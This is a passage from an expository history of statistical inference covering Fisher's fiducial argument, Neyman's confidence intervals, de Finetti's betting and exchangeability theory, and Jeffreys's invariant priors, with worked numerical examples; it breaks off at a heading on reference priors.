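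Fisher's fiducial argument of 1930 also applied to fewer problems than inverse probability did. It required a statistic that varies continuously, and the number of heads is discrete, so the argument could not give an exact answer to the problem Bayes had set.

### Neyman's confidence intervals

Jerzy Neyman moved from Warsaw to University College London in 1934. That June he read a paper on survey sampling, *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934), to the Royal Statistical Society. In it he recast Fisher's argument as a theory of "confidence intervals". He believed at the time that the two theories were essentially the same. According to *Can't Take the Fiducial Out of Fisher* (2016), he thought Fisher's references to the probability of a parameter were a slip of the tongue, natural enough in someone explaining a new idea.

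Three years later he explained why he avoided such talk himself. Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, distinguished random variables, whose values depend on the result of a random experiment, from unknown constants, such as the thousandth decimal of π. He did not know that digit, but no experiment could change it, so the probability that it is 9 is either 0 or 1. He said the same of the average income of the people living in London in 1935. Under his definitions, asking for the probability that it lay between £100 and £300 had no practical meaning.

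Both of Neyman's examples are quantities that someone could find out, the first by calculation and the second by asking every Londoner. His objection to priors therefore applied to any fixed quantity, whether or not it could be observed. He did not claim that his was the only legitimate theory of probability, and he compared choosing between rival theories to choosing between Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry.

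A confidence interval consists of the parameter values under which the data would not be too surprising. For the coin with seven heads in ten tosses, a chance of heads of 0.393 would give seven or more heads with probability 5 per cent, and a chance of 0.913 would give seven or fewer with probability 5 per cent. Neyman's method excludes values outside these limits, which gives an interval from 0.39 to 0.91. Whatever the coin's true chance of heads, intervals calculated this way contain it in at least 90 per cent of repetitions. The figure can exceed 90 per cent because the number of heads must be a whole number. The uniform prior gave a shorter interval, 0.44 to 0.86, and a 90 per cent probability that this particular coin's chance of heads lies within it.

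With continuous measurements, Fisher and Neyman could calculate the same limits but disagree about what they meant. In *The Design of Experiments*, Fisher used Darwin's data on fifteen pairs of plants, one of each pair cross-fertilized and the other self-fertilized. The crossed plants were taller by 20.93 eighths of an inch on average, with a standard error of 9.746. Adding and subtracting 2.145 standard errors, the appropriate value from the t-distribution, gives limits of 0.03 and 41.83 for the true mean difference. Neyman's theory gives the same limits. He would say that before the experiment there was a 95 per cent probability that the limits would enclose the true difference, but that once they have been calculated nothing random is left, and they either enclose it or do not.

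Fisher thought this perverse. He argued in 1955 that if a general statement about samples is true, it must remain true when the observed numbers are put into it, and that denying this meant denying elementary logic. In *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, Neyman (1956) replied that probability statements about random variables usually stop being valid when particular values replace the variables. Neyman was right on this point of logic. A fair die has probability one half of showing more than three, but if it has already shown a two, we cannot substitute that value and conclude that two exceeds three with probability one half.

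The statistician Arthur Bowley immediately noticed a drawback of Neyman's position. A person who has done a survey wants to know how probable it is that the true proportion lies within the limits she has calculated, and Neyman's theory does not give that probability. Bowley moved the vote of thanks for the 1934 paper, but according to the Statistics Canada history *The Second Controversy*, he wondered whether the confidence might be a "confidence trick" and was not prepared to accept Neyman's way of thinking.

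### Where Fisher and Neyman parted

Fisher was one of the few who spoke well of Neyman's paper in 1934. He called it a "wide and very handsome" generalization of his own argument, but he worried, mainly because Neyman allowed an interval to rest on any statistic, including one that wasted part of the data. For example, statisticians can measure the spread of a normal sample by the standard deviation or by the average distance from the mean. Both give intervals with correct 95 per cent coverage, but the intervals differ. Fisher said that statements based on the average distance were true so long as nobody took them for the whole truth. He accepted only the interval based on the standard deviation, because it uses all the information about the spread.

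A standard example shows what bothered him. Suppose a measurement always falls within half an inch of the true length and is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Someone measures twice and reports the interval between her two readings. In the long run, half of such intervals contain the true length, so the rule has 50 per cent coverage. But if her readings are 0.9 inches apart, the interval is certain to contain the true length, because two readings on the same side of it can't differ by more than half an inch. If they are 0.01 inches apart, only about one such interval in a hundred contains it. Reporting 50 per cent in either case would ignore the distance between her readings. Zabell thinks the theory of confidence intervals has yet to resolve which features of the actual data a statement of confidence should take into account.

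Fisher and Neyman disagreed because they had different purposes. In 1933 Neyman and Egon Pearson, Karl Pearson's son, wrote of looking for rules to govern our behaviour such that "we shall not be too often wrong". Fisher wanted to know what a scientist may conclude from a single sample. In March 1935 he attacked another of Neyman's papers so sharply that the two spent years at University College London barely on speaking terms.

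### Why the fiducial argument failed

Neyman had claimed to handle several unknown parameters at once, and in 1935 Fisher set out to do the same with fiducial distributions. He started with observable quantities. From one normal sample he derived a fiducial distribution for a single further observation, then for the mean and standard deviation of a second sample. He then let the second sample grow without limit, so that its mean and standard deviation became those of the population. He treated the resulting joint distribution of the two parameters as an ordinary probability distribution, from which one could calculate probabilities for any quantity that depends on them.

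In 1936 the statistician Maurice Bartlett objected to Fisher's treatment of the difference between the means of two populations whose spreads may differ, now known as the Behrens–Fisher problem. He showed that Fisher's intervals for this difference did not have the coverage they should. Fisher's first reply was unconvincing. By 1939 he was arguing that coverage was irrelevant, because an inference from a particular pair of samples cannot depend on other samples that nobody has drawn. That view may be reasonable, but it gave up the only justification he had offered in 1930, which was that the 5 per cent was a proportion of all samples.

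Dawid gives an example in which the trouble is much larger. Fifty unknown quantities are each measured once, with a normal error whose standard deviation is 1, and the aim is to estimate the sum of their squares. The fiducial distribution of each quantity is a normal curve centred on its measurement. Measurement error increases the sum of squares by 50 on average, so if the squared measurements add up to 100, the true sum is probably near 50. The joint fiducial distribution instead adds another 50, which gives a mean of 150 and a central 95 per cent interval of 109 to 196. Applying Fisher's original method directly to the sum of squares gives an interval of 21 to 89, which does not overlap the first.

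In 1958 the British statistician Dennis Lindley settled when a fiducial distribution for a single parameter is also a Bayesian posterior. Write F(t; φ) for the probability that a statistic is at most t when the parameter is φ. The fiducial density of φ is −∂F/∂φ. A posterior density is the prior π(φ) times the likelihood ∂F/∂t, divided by some c(t) that makes the total probability 1. If the two are equal, then

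−(∂F/∂φ) ÷ (∂F/∂t) = π(φ)/c(t).

Let A(t) be the integral of c and B(φ) the integral of π. The equation then holds only if F is a function of A(t) − B(φ). After a suitable change of scale, changing the parameter then shifts the distribution of the statistic without altering its shape. Statisticians call this a location model, and a familiar case is an instrument whose errors do not depend on the size of what it measures. The matching prior is uniform on the new scale. The distribution of the correlation coefficient cannot be put in this form, so no prior leads to the fiducial distribution in Fisher's first example.

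In 1956 Fisher proposed to use a fiducial distribution from one set of data as the prior for another. Bayes's theorem then has to apply, even if, as a defender could reply, fiducial probabilities were never supposed to be Bayesian. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used a cube to show that the same data can then give different answers depending on which measurement comes first. Suppose someone measures the edge L with a normal error, and separately measures the volume L³ with a normal error. The fiducial distribution from the edge measurement is the posterior from a prior uniform in L, and the one from the volume measurement is the posterior from a prior uniform in L³. If she starts with the edge and then brings in the volume by Bayes's theorem, she gets one distribution for L. If she starts with the volume, she gets that distribution multiplied by L² and rescaled. Fisher's own method was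 therefore open to the objection from change of scale that he had brought against Bayes in 1922.

Fisher's last defence, also from 1956, was that a probability applies to an individual case if the case belongs to a set with no recognizable subset in which the probability differs. He asserted that intervals based on the t-distribution met this condition when nothing was known about the parameters beforehand. In 1963, a year after Fisher died, Robert Buehler and Alan Feddersen showed that they do not. With two observations, the 50 per cent interval runs from the smaller to the larger. This interval contains the true mean more than half the time among samples in which the absolute value of the sum is at most one and a half times that of the difference. This holds whatever the mean and standard deviation are, and such samples can be recognized from the data alone.

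Zabell calls the fiducial argument Fisher's "one great failure" and says that in his lifetime it never became a theory, only a collection of examples and aims. Part of the confusion came from Fisher's habit of changing his mind without saying so. Up to 1953, *The Design of Experiments* stated that fiducial and inverse probabilities differ in "logical content". In the next edition he changed "content" to "basis", dropping his 1930 explanation. He once admitted privately to Savage, "I don't understand yet what fiducial probability does." Most statisticians had long preferred Neyman's intervals, whose guarantees were clear, and the fiducial argument went largely unused until some statisticians revived it this century.

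## De Finetti restricts probability to observables, 1931 to 1980

In October 1937 Neyman lectured on statistical estimation at a conference in Geneva. Bruno de Finetti, then an actuary in Trieste, commented on the lecture and disagreed with him about the role of Bayes's theorem. They also differed on which quantities can have a probability. Neyman would not assign a probability to the average income of Londoners in 1935 because the figure was fixed. By de Finetti's standard, a person can have a probability for it, since asking every Londoner would show whether she had bet correctly. The same standard rules out a probability for the coin's θ, because no inquiry would reveal its value.

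Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, find this subjective theory almost complete in papers de Finetti published in 1931. His later books explained it at greater length but changed little of substance.

### Probability as a betting price

In *On the Probability Concept*, de Finetti (1933) measured probability by a fair price. If a person values a promise of 100 lire, payable if an event occurs, at 30 lire, she gives the event a probability of 0.30. She must be willing to buy or sell at that rate for any sum, which stops her from quoting a low price in the hope of buying or a high one in the hope of selling.

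De Finetti called this kind of definition operational and modeled it on Einstein's treatment of simultaneity. Saying that two distant events are simultaneous requires a procedure for checking it, and Einstein supplied one that uses light signals. In *La prévision*, de Finetti (1937) applied the same requirement to every scientific notion. *Some philosophical reflections on de Finetti's thought* quotes a translation in which he says that a notion is "only a word without meaning" until we know how to verify statements that use it.

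A person cannot price related events independently of one another. De Finetti's example is a match that a team may win, draw or lose. Suppose she prices a promise to pay 100 lire at 40 lire for a win, 20 for a draw and 30 for a loss. An opponent can buy all three promises from her for 90 lire and collect 100 whatever the result. If her prices add up to more than 100, he sells her the promises instead, as with the overpriced tickets on heads and tails.

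A similar argument covers learning from data. In de Finetti's theory the probability of B given A is the price of a bet on B that both parties call off, with no money changing hands, if A does not happen. Suppose she values a promise of 100 lire at

- 50 lire, if it pays on heads at the first toss
- 40 lire, if it pays on heads at both tosses
- 60 lire, if it pays on heads at the second toss and both parties call it off when the first lands tails.

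An opponent sells her the promise on both tosses and buys the called-off promise from her. He also pays her 30 lire for a promise of 60 lire if the first toss lands heads. Her gains in lire are as follows.

| Tosses | Both heads (she buys) | Called-off bet (she sells) | First toss (she sells) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | +60 | −40 | −30 | −10 |
| Heads, tails | −40 | +60 | −30 | −10 |
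| Tails first | −40 | 0 | +30 | −10 |

To avoid the loss, she must price a bet on two heads at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of its payout, or 30 lire per 100. This is the multiplication rule, and Bayes's theorem follows from it.

Coherence otherwise leaves her free to choose her prices. Prices of 10, 10 and 80 on the match are as coherent as 40, 20 and 40. De Finetti compared the theory with logic. If Socrates is a tree and trees are snakes, we can infer that Socrates is a snake, but we can't use logic to determine whether he is a tree.

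Betting has a drawback as a way of finding out what someone thinks. Her opponent may know more than she does, and she may then protect herself by quoting a price that isn't her real one. For this reason, according to Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti later preferred a penalty. She states a number d for an event and pays (1 − d)² if it happens and d² if it doesn't, in some unit of money. If her real probability is p, she expects to pay

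p(1 − d)² + (1 − p)d² = (d − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when d = p, so honesty is her best policy. Incoherence again costs her money. If she states 0.6 for heads and 0.6 for tails, she pays 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 however the coin lands, whereas 0.5 for each would have cost her 0.50.

### A bet on an unknown probability

Suppose instead that the promise pays 100 lire if the coin's θ is above one half. With a uniform prior and seven heads in ten tosses, she would value it at 89 lire. But no result of the tosses would ever oblige anyone to pay. Even after 600,000 heads in a million tosses, her opponent could object that a coin with θ = 0.4 has a tiny chance of giving that result.

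The requirement of coherence then places no constraint on her. As Berkovitz points out, bets on unverifiable events are never settled, so nobody loses them. She could agree to pay 90 lire on settlement for a bet that θ is above one half and another 90 for a bet that it is not, and she would never lose money. The penalty doesn't constrain her either, since nobody could work out what she owes.

De Finetti contrasted the coin with an urn of unknown composition from which balls are drawn with replacement. Anyone can tip out the urn and count the balls, although many statisticians would treat the two cases in the same way. "The probability of white, given that 70 of the 100 balls are white" is the price of an ordinary bet, which the parties call off if the count is different. "The probability of heads, given that θ is 0.7" would be the price of a bet that holds only if θ is 0.7, and the parties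 could never discover whether they had a bet. They might examine the coin and observe that it is bent, but the bend is not a probability.

This is why de Finetti called unknown probabilities metaphysical. As Cifarelli and Regazzini explain his view, anyone who uses them must believe that a second probability law, unknown to her, lies behind her own opinion about the tosses and corresponds to something real. His slogan "Probability does not exist" expressed his view that there is no such law.

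In 1933 de Finetti had already argued against the frequentist reply that θ is the proportion of heads in an endless series of tosses. He objected that forecasting this limiting proportion means judging "an imaginary event which is practically incontrollable", by which he meant that no one can check it. The limit also has no strict connection with the tosses that people care about, because it would stay the same however the first billion results were changed. In his example, if infant mortality fell towards zero for ever, the limiting frequency of deaths would be zero, but no insurance company could ignore the deaths in the meantime.

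### Exchangeable tosses

De Finetti had to explain why statisticians who speak of an unknown probability still reason sensibly about coins. They say that the tosses are independent, with a fixed but unknown probability of heads. For a subjectivist, though, two events are independent if learning about one would not change her price for a bet on the other. Someone who raises her price for a bet on heads after seeing seven heads in ten tosses does not regard the tosses as independent. De Finetti needed a different condition that a person could state entirely in terms of results she might observe.

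He chose exchangeability as the condition. A person regards the tosses as exchangeable if her probability for a sequence of any given length depends only on how many heads it contains, not on their order. She gives heads-heads-tails the same probability as heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads. Cifarelli and Regazzini report that de Finetti saw this as the correct way to express the idea of repeating an observation under similar conditions. He presented it at the Bologna mathematical congress of 1928. The French mathematician Jules Haag had defined the same property in Toronto four years earlier, apparently without de Finetti's knowledge.

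Exchangeability is itself an opinion, and a person may have reasons not to hold it. In *La prévision* de Finetti imagined a series of trials in which successes and failures strictly alternate. Someone who regards the trials as exchangeable must make the same forecast after this series as after an irregular one with equally many successes. Most people would instead expect the alternation to continue, which means they never regarded the trials as exchangeable. For his own lecture at Geneva he weakened the condition to cover several series at once, and called the weaker condition partial exchangeability. With two different coins, for example, a person may think that the order of each coin's tosses does not matter, but that it does matter which coin gave which result.

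### The representation theorem

Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and suppose that a person regards an unending sequence of tosses as exchangeable. De Finetti proved that there is then exactly one probability distribution F on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every sequence x₁, …, xₙ containing s heads,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dF(θ).

The expression under the integral is the probability of the sequence if the tosses are independent and each lands heads with probability θ. The integral averages this probability over θ, with weights given by F, so her probabilities are a mixture of those for independent tosses. They are the same as if she believed in an unknown θ and gave it the prior F.

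De Finetti's original proof used Fourier methods. In *La prévision* he repeated a simpler argument by the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin, which needs little more than counting. Take a much longer run of N tosses that begins with the n in question, and suppose it contains M heads in all. Every arrangement of those M heads is equally probable, because order does not matter. Write C(N, M) for the number of ways to choose M places out of N. Of the C(N, M) arrangements, C(N − n, M − s) begin with the given sequence, because the remaining M − s heads can fall anywhere in the remaining N − n places. Averaging over the possible values of M gives

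P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ P(M heads in N tosses) × C(N − n, M − s)/C(N, M).

The ratio is the probability of drawing the sequence, without replacement, from an urn that holds N balls, of which M are white. In a large urn, putting each ball back before the next draw would hardly change this probability. For two heads in a row when 70 per cent of the balls are white, the ratio is 0.4667 with ten balls and 0.4898 with a thousand, and it approaches 0.7², or 0.49, as N grows. In general it approaches θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ, where θ is the proportion M/N.

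It remains to show that her distribution for M/N converges as N grows. Her probability for a run of n heads does not depend on N, and by the formula and the previous step, it nearly equals her average of (M/N)ⁿ. So as N grows, the average of each power of M/N approaches her probability for the corresponding run. On the interval from 0 to 1, these averages determine the distribution, as they did in the argument that only the uniform prior makes all counts equally probable. The distribution of M/N therefore approaches a limit, which is F.

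The proof shows that F approximates her opinion about the proportion of heads in a very long run of tosses. Her prices for runs of heads are enough to determine F. If those prices are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, F is the uniform distribution. If they are 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, F is the Beta(1/2,1/2) distribution that came from Fisher's angle. If they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, F puts all its weight on one half.

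An urn scheme studied by the mathematician George Pólya produces exchangeable draws without a fixed parameter. The urn starts with one white and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The probability of white, white, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the probability of white, black, white is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, also 1/12. The draws are exchangeable and F is uniform, so a statistician who saw only the colours could analyse them as tosses of a coin with an unknown θ and a uniform prior, even though the composition of the urn changes after every draw.

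De Finetti described the theorem as "a bridge connecting this new approach with the old" in his 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part IV)* reproduces in part. Bayesians can still calculate with priors and likelihoods without having to suppose that a coin has an unknown probability. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, likewise recommends such theorems to economists and statisticians as a context for viewing parameters, priors and likelihoods.

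De Finetti also used exchangeability to explain why observed frequencies guide forecasts. He proved that a person who regards the tosses of a coin as exchangeable must be nearly certain that, after enough of them, her probability for the next head will be close to the proportion of heads so far. But this describes only what she expects to happen. Someone convinced that the coin is fair satisfies the theorem because she expects the proportion to be near one half, and if it turns out to be 0.7, her probability for the next head will still be one half. De Finetti accepted this. He thought that extensive experience usually brings people's forecasts together, but that "discordant opinions are always legitimate".

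### How much the theorem delivers

The theorem shows that an exchangeable opinion is equivalent to some prior. Every distribution F leads to an exchangeable opinion, so the theorem does not support the uniform prior or any other automatic choice. To derive F, a person would need a price for every run of heads, however long, and nobody has such a list. Although the prior follows logically from opinions about observables, people usually work in the reverse order, choosing a convenient F and then asking whether they can accept what it implies about the tosses.

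With measurements instead of heads and tails, exchangeability alone implies much less, because the mixture runs over every possible distribution, including ones that no formula with a few parameters describes. Cifarelli and Regazzini quote the American statistician Persi Diaconis, who remarked in 1988 that most people find it "hard to meaningfully quantify a prior distribution over so large a space". To get a familiar model, a person needs stronger opinions about the observables. For example, if her joint probability density for any number of measurement errors depends only on the sum of their squares, the errors are a mixture of normal distributions with mean zero, and the only parameter left is their spread. Few scientists hold such an opinion beforehand. They are more likely to choose the normal model first and learn later that it commits them to this opinion.

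If θ is a limiting frequency, it is no more observable than the unknown probability it replaced, and de Finetti himself had ridiculed forecasts of limiting frequencies. He also had a mathematical reason not to rely on the limit. Modern probability theory usually assumes countable additivity, the rule that for an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. With this rule, the proportion of heads in an exchangeable sequence has a limit with probability 1, and further results follow, such as Doob's theorem on the convergence of posteriors. But the betting argument combines only finitely many bets at a time, so it supports additivity only for finitely many events.

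An example he gave in 1930 shows what can happen without the stronger rule. It includes only endless sequences of tosses with at least one head but finitely many heads, so the proportion of heads in each sequence tends to zero. For each n, he divides the probability equally among the 2ⁿ − 1 sequences whose last head comes no later than toss n. When n is 10, heads on the first toss has probability 512/1023, just over one half. As n grows, the probabilities for any finite set of tosses approach those for independent tosses of a fair coin. In the limit, a person can price every bet on finitely many tosses as if the coin were fair and still be certain that the long-run proportion of heads is zero. Her prices are coherent, and no finite series of tosses would count against her certainty.

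The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet replied that such examples were interesting but lost their meaning if one assumed countable additivity. That is true, but the existence of the limiting frequency then depends on a convention that no observation can test. Cifarelli and Regazzini therefore recommend stating the theorem in its weaker form, with F as the limit of her opinions about finite proportions. The stronger form, in which the tosses are independent given a random quantity θ, tempts statisticians to draw conclusions about an unobservable θ.

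A follower of de Finetti can take this advice and replace θ wherever it occurs. She can swap a bet that θ is above one half for a bet that more than half of the next 10,000 tosses will land heads. After seven heads in ten tosses with a uniform prior, both have probability 0.89. Tossing the coin for an afternoon or two would settle the second bet. This answers the charge that de Finetti let an unobservable parameter back in, as long as she treats statements about θ as approximations to statements about long but finite runs.

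### Sequences that come to an end

Anyone who restricts herself to finite runs has to give up the exact form of the theorem. For example, someone might draw both balls, without replacement, from an urn that holds one white and one black. White-black and black-white each have probability one half, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of independent draws reproduces these probabilities. If each draw gives white with probability θ, the chance that both have the same colour is θ² + (1 − θ)², which is at least one half for every θ, and so is any average over θ. The urn never gives two balls of the same colour.

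The proof fails here because it requires a much longer exchangeable run that starts with the given draws, and these draws cannot be extended even to three. If the first two of three exchangeable draws always differ, then every pair must always differ, which is impossible with only two colours. De Finetti returned to the matter in 1969 and studied how far a finite sequence can be extended without losing its exchangeability.

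An exact result for finite sequences suits de Finetti's philosophy better than his famous theorem for infinite ones. The counting formula in the proof holds for any N without taking a limit. A person who regards N tosses as exchangeable has the same probabilities as someone drawing without replacement from an urn of N balls, of which an uncertain number M represent heads. Her "prior" is her distribution for M, the total number of heads, which she can observe by completing the tosses. Prevost and L'Huilier's urn of 1799 was the special case in which every value of M is equally probable.

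Diaconis and his colleague David Freedman worked out in 1980 how much error the usual formula with θ introduces. Define the distance between two probability distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For the first k results of an exchangeable sequence of N zeros and ones, Diaconis and Freedman proved that some mixture of independent tosses lies within a distance of

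2k/N.

(They defined the distance as twice this difference, so their own bound is 4k/N.) If a pollster questions ten people out of a thousand and regards all thousand answers as exchangeable, she can treat the ten answers as tosses of a coin with an unknown θ, and no probability will be wrong by more than 0.02.

A cruder bound, k(k − 1)/(2N), has a short proof. Suppose we draw k balls from an urn of N, putting each one back. Unless the same ball turns up twice, the result is like drawing without replacement. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of draws, and each pair has one chance in N of being the same ball, so the probability of any repetition is at most k(k − 1)/(2N). The probability of any event therefore differs by at most that amount between the two ways of drawing. For both draws from the urn with two balls, the bound is one half, which equals the actual distance from the closest mixture,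 a fair coin. The bound 2k/N is better for samples of more than five.

Both bounds are useful only when the sample is a small part of a larger exchangeable sequence. Someone who samples most of a population should work with M directly. But when the larger sequence could be very long, as with coin tosses, the failure of the exact theorem only slightly weakens de Finetti's argument.

### Hintikka's defence and the instrumentalist reading

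The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka thought that de Finetti had dismissed the older way of speaking too quickly when he called the definition of independent events with a fixed but unknown probability "nebulous and unsatisfactory". In *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, Hintikka (1970) pointed out that de Finetti himself had written, in an encyclopedia article, that for a subjectivist "independent" means "devoid of influence on my opinion", which Hintikka considered a fairly clear notion.

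A follower of de Finetti can agree that the remark is clear but deny that it helps. It explains independence in a person's actual opinion, but tosses with an unknown θ are independent only in the opinion she would have if she knew θ, and on de Finetti's view she could never know θ.

Hintikka also discussed the contrast between the coin and the urn, which seemed to him to rest on the fact that one can directly verify the proportions in an urn. He asked in passing whether this assumes that the urn is finite. It does, because the proportion in an infinite urn would be as unobservable as the coin's θ. De Finetti's distinction between the observable and the metaphysical is therefore one between finite and infinite collections, and the proportion in an urn too large for anyone to empty is observable only in principle.

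The philosopher Ian Hacking had appealed to de Finetti in denying that it makes sense to bet on general laws. Hintikka's most constructive point was his reply that de Finetti's results show precisely what such a bet means for a subjectivist. For example, a person might give probability 0.1 to the law that a coin always lands heads, and spread the other 0.9 uniformly over θ. Her price for a bet that pays 1 if the first n tosses all land heads is then 0.1 + 0.9/(n + 1). This price is 0.19 for nine tosses and 0.109 for ninety-nine, and it approaches 0.1 as n grows. Her probability for the law is therefore the limit of her prices for bets that a finite number of tosses can settle. After ninety-nine heads in a row, her probability for the law has risen to 0.92.

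Unlike a statement about θ, such a law can be refuted by a single tail. Someone who bets on it can lose but can never collect. A strict follower of de Finetti would say that the 0.92 is shorthand for her price on a long further run of heads, which for the next 10,000 tosses is also 0.92. Hintikka's argument shows that a subjectivist can give talk of unknown probabilities a definite meaning, but not that this meaning goes beyond observables, because it comes entirely from prices on finite runs.

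Berkovitz defends de Finetti on different grounds, arguing that he used betting to measure probability, not to define it. Many philosophers read de Finetti as defining probability by betting behaviour, and object that a person may have opinions she would never bet on, or may bet in ways that misrepresent her opinions. But de Finetti himself worried that people might care too much or too little about the money, and that a clever opponent might lead them to hide what they thought. Neither worry would make sense if probability were defined as the betting price. De Finetti also didn't think he had changed the concept of probability when he replaced bets with penalties.

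On this reading, probabilities are instruments for coping with uncertainty. Coherence matters because incoherent opinions are less useful whatever happens, and opinions about unverifiable events have no use at all. The demand for observables then no longer depends on a general theory of meaning like the one in *La prévision*, which would be hard to defend today. But the demand also becomes easier to resist, because a prior for θ is useful in calculating forecasts, and a Bayesian who judges opinions by their usefulness can keep it for that reason. De Finetti could agree so long as she judges the quality of her opinions by the forecasts and not by the distribution for θ. Geisser would later ask statisticians to report their conclusions as predictions of observables.

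Berkovitz also notes that de Finetti was flexible about what counts as verifiable. He admitted that the notion was "often vague and illusive" and came in degrees, and he was willing to include cases in which verification was highly theoretical or idealized. This allows the very large urn and a run of tosses longer than anyone will complete. A critic may ask why it should not also allow θ, as the result of an idealized experiment that never ends. The best reply available to a follower of de Finetti is that each toss brings a bet on 10,000 tosses closer to settlement, and the last toss settles it, whereas a bet on the limit is as open after a billion tosses as it was before the first.

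## Rules that supply a prior automatically, from 1939

De Finetti left people free to hold any coherent prior. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, wanted a rule that would lead scientists with the same information to the same prior. He published his *Theory of Probability* in 1939 and, in the second edition in 1948, added the rule now named after him.

According to Geisser (1978), in *Contributions of Sir Harold Jeffreys to Bayesian Inference*, Jeffreys took probability to be a relation between data and a conclusion, a degree of reasonable belief. On this view a prior expresses what someone may reasonably believe before seeing the data, not how often a parameter takes each value. If she knows nothing relevant, the prior should express her ignorance. Jeffreys also accepted unobservable parameters, having given up an early view that everything in a scientific law must be separately observable.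 Geisser still considered him a predictivist at heart, and was surprised at how few predictions his books contain.

### The third measurement

Jeffreys worked on earthquakes, and *The Fisher–Jeffreys Exchange, 1932–1934* (2002) traces his dispute with Fisher to that work. Seismologists' average travel times for earthquake waves could be wrong by up to 30 seconds, and Jeffreys began to apply inverse probability to such data. In 1932 he considered normally distributed measurements with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. He gave a probability of 1/3 that a third measurement would fall between the first two, because each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one.

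He then looked for a prior that gives this answer. A uniform prior for μ, combined with a prior for σ proportional to 1/σ, does so. If the two measurements are a distance d apart and the third lies u above their midpoint, the predictive density of u is proportional to

1/(3d² + 4u²),

and exactly a third of the area under this curve lies between −d/2 and d/2. The prior gives σ the same weight between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on without end, so its total weight is infinite. Statisticians call such a prior improper. It is not a probability distribution, although the posterior it leads to may be one.

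Fisher (1933) objected that, for any fixed σ, the third measurement is the middle one in a third of all sets of three. This holds whatever distribution σ has, so it cannot single out one prior. For a particular pair of measurements, the probability that the third falls between them depends on how far apart they are. If they are a tenth of σ apart, it is at most 4 per cent. Jeffreys protested that Fisher had reached an absurdity only "by integrating with respect to all values of the observed measures". Fisher answered that he was "not inclined to deny that the integrations reduce Jeffreys' theory to absurdity".

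Fisher and Jeffreys were discussing different probabilities. Fisher's 1/3 was a proportion of all sets of three measurements, while Jeffreys wanted 1/3 for every particular pair, because someone who knows nothing about σ can't tell whether d is large or small. No proper prior expresses ignorance that strong. Anyone with an opinion about σ would think a sufficiently close pair was a coincidence and expect the third measurement to fall outside it. Lane (1980) judged in *Fisher, Jeffreys, and the Nature of Probability* that Fisher rejected some parts of the Bayesian theory and failed to understand others.

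The mathematician E. T. Whittaker refereed Jeffreys's reply to Fisher for the Royal Society. In *Referee's report by Edmund Taylor Whittaker* (1933), he recommended publishing it and then accepting no more papers on the controversy. Jeffreys and Fisher nevertheless published again in 1934, after discussing by letter how each should take account of the other's paper. *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (Senn, 2009) quotes a letter in which Jeffreys called the principle behind equal prior probabilities "an expression of lack of prejudice".

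Jeffreys admitted in the same letter that scientists have a prejudice in favour of general laws, and he would not call it wrong. He therefore kept the remedy that he and Wrinch had proposed in 1919, which gave extra prior probability to all trials turning out alike. In the version Geisser describes, for a very large population, all successes and all failures each have prior probability 1/4, and the other half is spread evenly over the proportions in between. A law that has held in n trials then has probability (n + 1)/(n + 3), or 11/13 after ten. Senn observes that Jeffreys was in effect justifying the premise by the conclusion he needed.

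Few statisticians followed Jeffreys at the time. In *Referee's report by Alexander Craig Aitken*, Aitken (1937) declined to referee another of Jeffreys's papers because he felt "incapacitated from believing in prior probability distributions of parameters".

### A prior that survives a change of scale

Fisher had objected in 1922 that a prior which is uniform on one scale is not uniform on another. Jeffreys answered with a rule based on what statisticians now call the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to a small change in the parameter. To find it for one toss of a coin, write x = 1 for heads and x = 0 for tails. The logarithm of the likelihood is

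x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p),

and its slope with respect to p is (x − p)/(p(1 − p)). The information is the average of the squared slope. Since (x − p)² averages p(1 − p),

I(p) = p(1 − p)/[p(1 − p)]² = 1/(p(1 − p)).

Jeffreys's prior is proportional to the square root of the information, here 1/√(p(1 − p)). This is the Beta(1/2,1/2) distribution.

Now replace p with any other smooth scale φ. The slope with respect to φ is the slope with respect to p multiplied by dp/dφ, so

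I(φ) = I(p)(dp/dφ)², and therefore √I(φ) dφ = √I(p) dp.

Applying the rule to φ therefore gives the same prior as applying it to p. On Fisher's angle, for example, dp/dθ = √(p(1 − p)), so the information is 1 everywhere and the rule gives a uniform prior. Fisher had used this angle to show that the choice of scale was arbitrary, and he happened to pick the scale on which Jeffreys's prior is uniform.

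Consistency across scales doesn't show that the prior represents ignorance, since someone who knows nothing about the coin has no more evidence for this prior than for the uniform one. In *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008) find almost no motivation for the rule in Jeffreys's book beyond invariance.

Jeffreys (1948), in *Theory of Probability*, was not satisfied that his rule was the only one of its kind or even the best. For the correlation coefficient he derived three different priors and concluded that he could not call any of them better than the uniform distribution. He also thought the choice seldom mattered much, because an ordinary change of prior has about as much effect as one extra observation.

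Jeffreys sometimes abandoned the rule when there were several parameters. Applied to μ and σ together, it gives a prior proportional to 1/σ². The probability that a third measurement falls between the first two is then 1/2, which contradicts the argument he had defended against Fisher. The error can also grow with the number of unknowns. If someone measures each of several objects twice with the same σ, the posterior for σ² centres near half the true value, even when the number of objects is very large. Robert and colleagues explain that Jeffreys went back to 1/σ in such cases.

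### Reference priors

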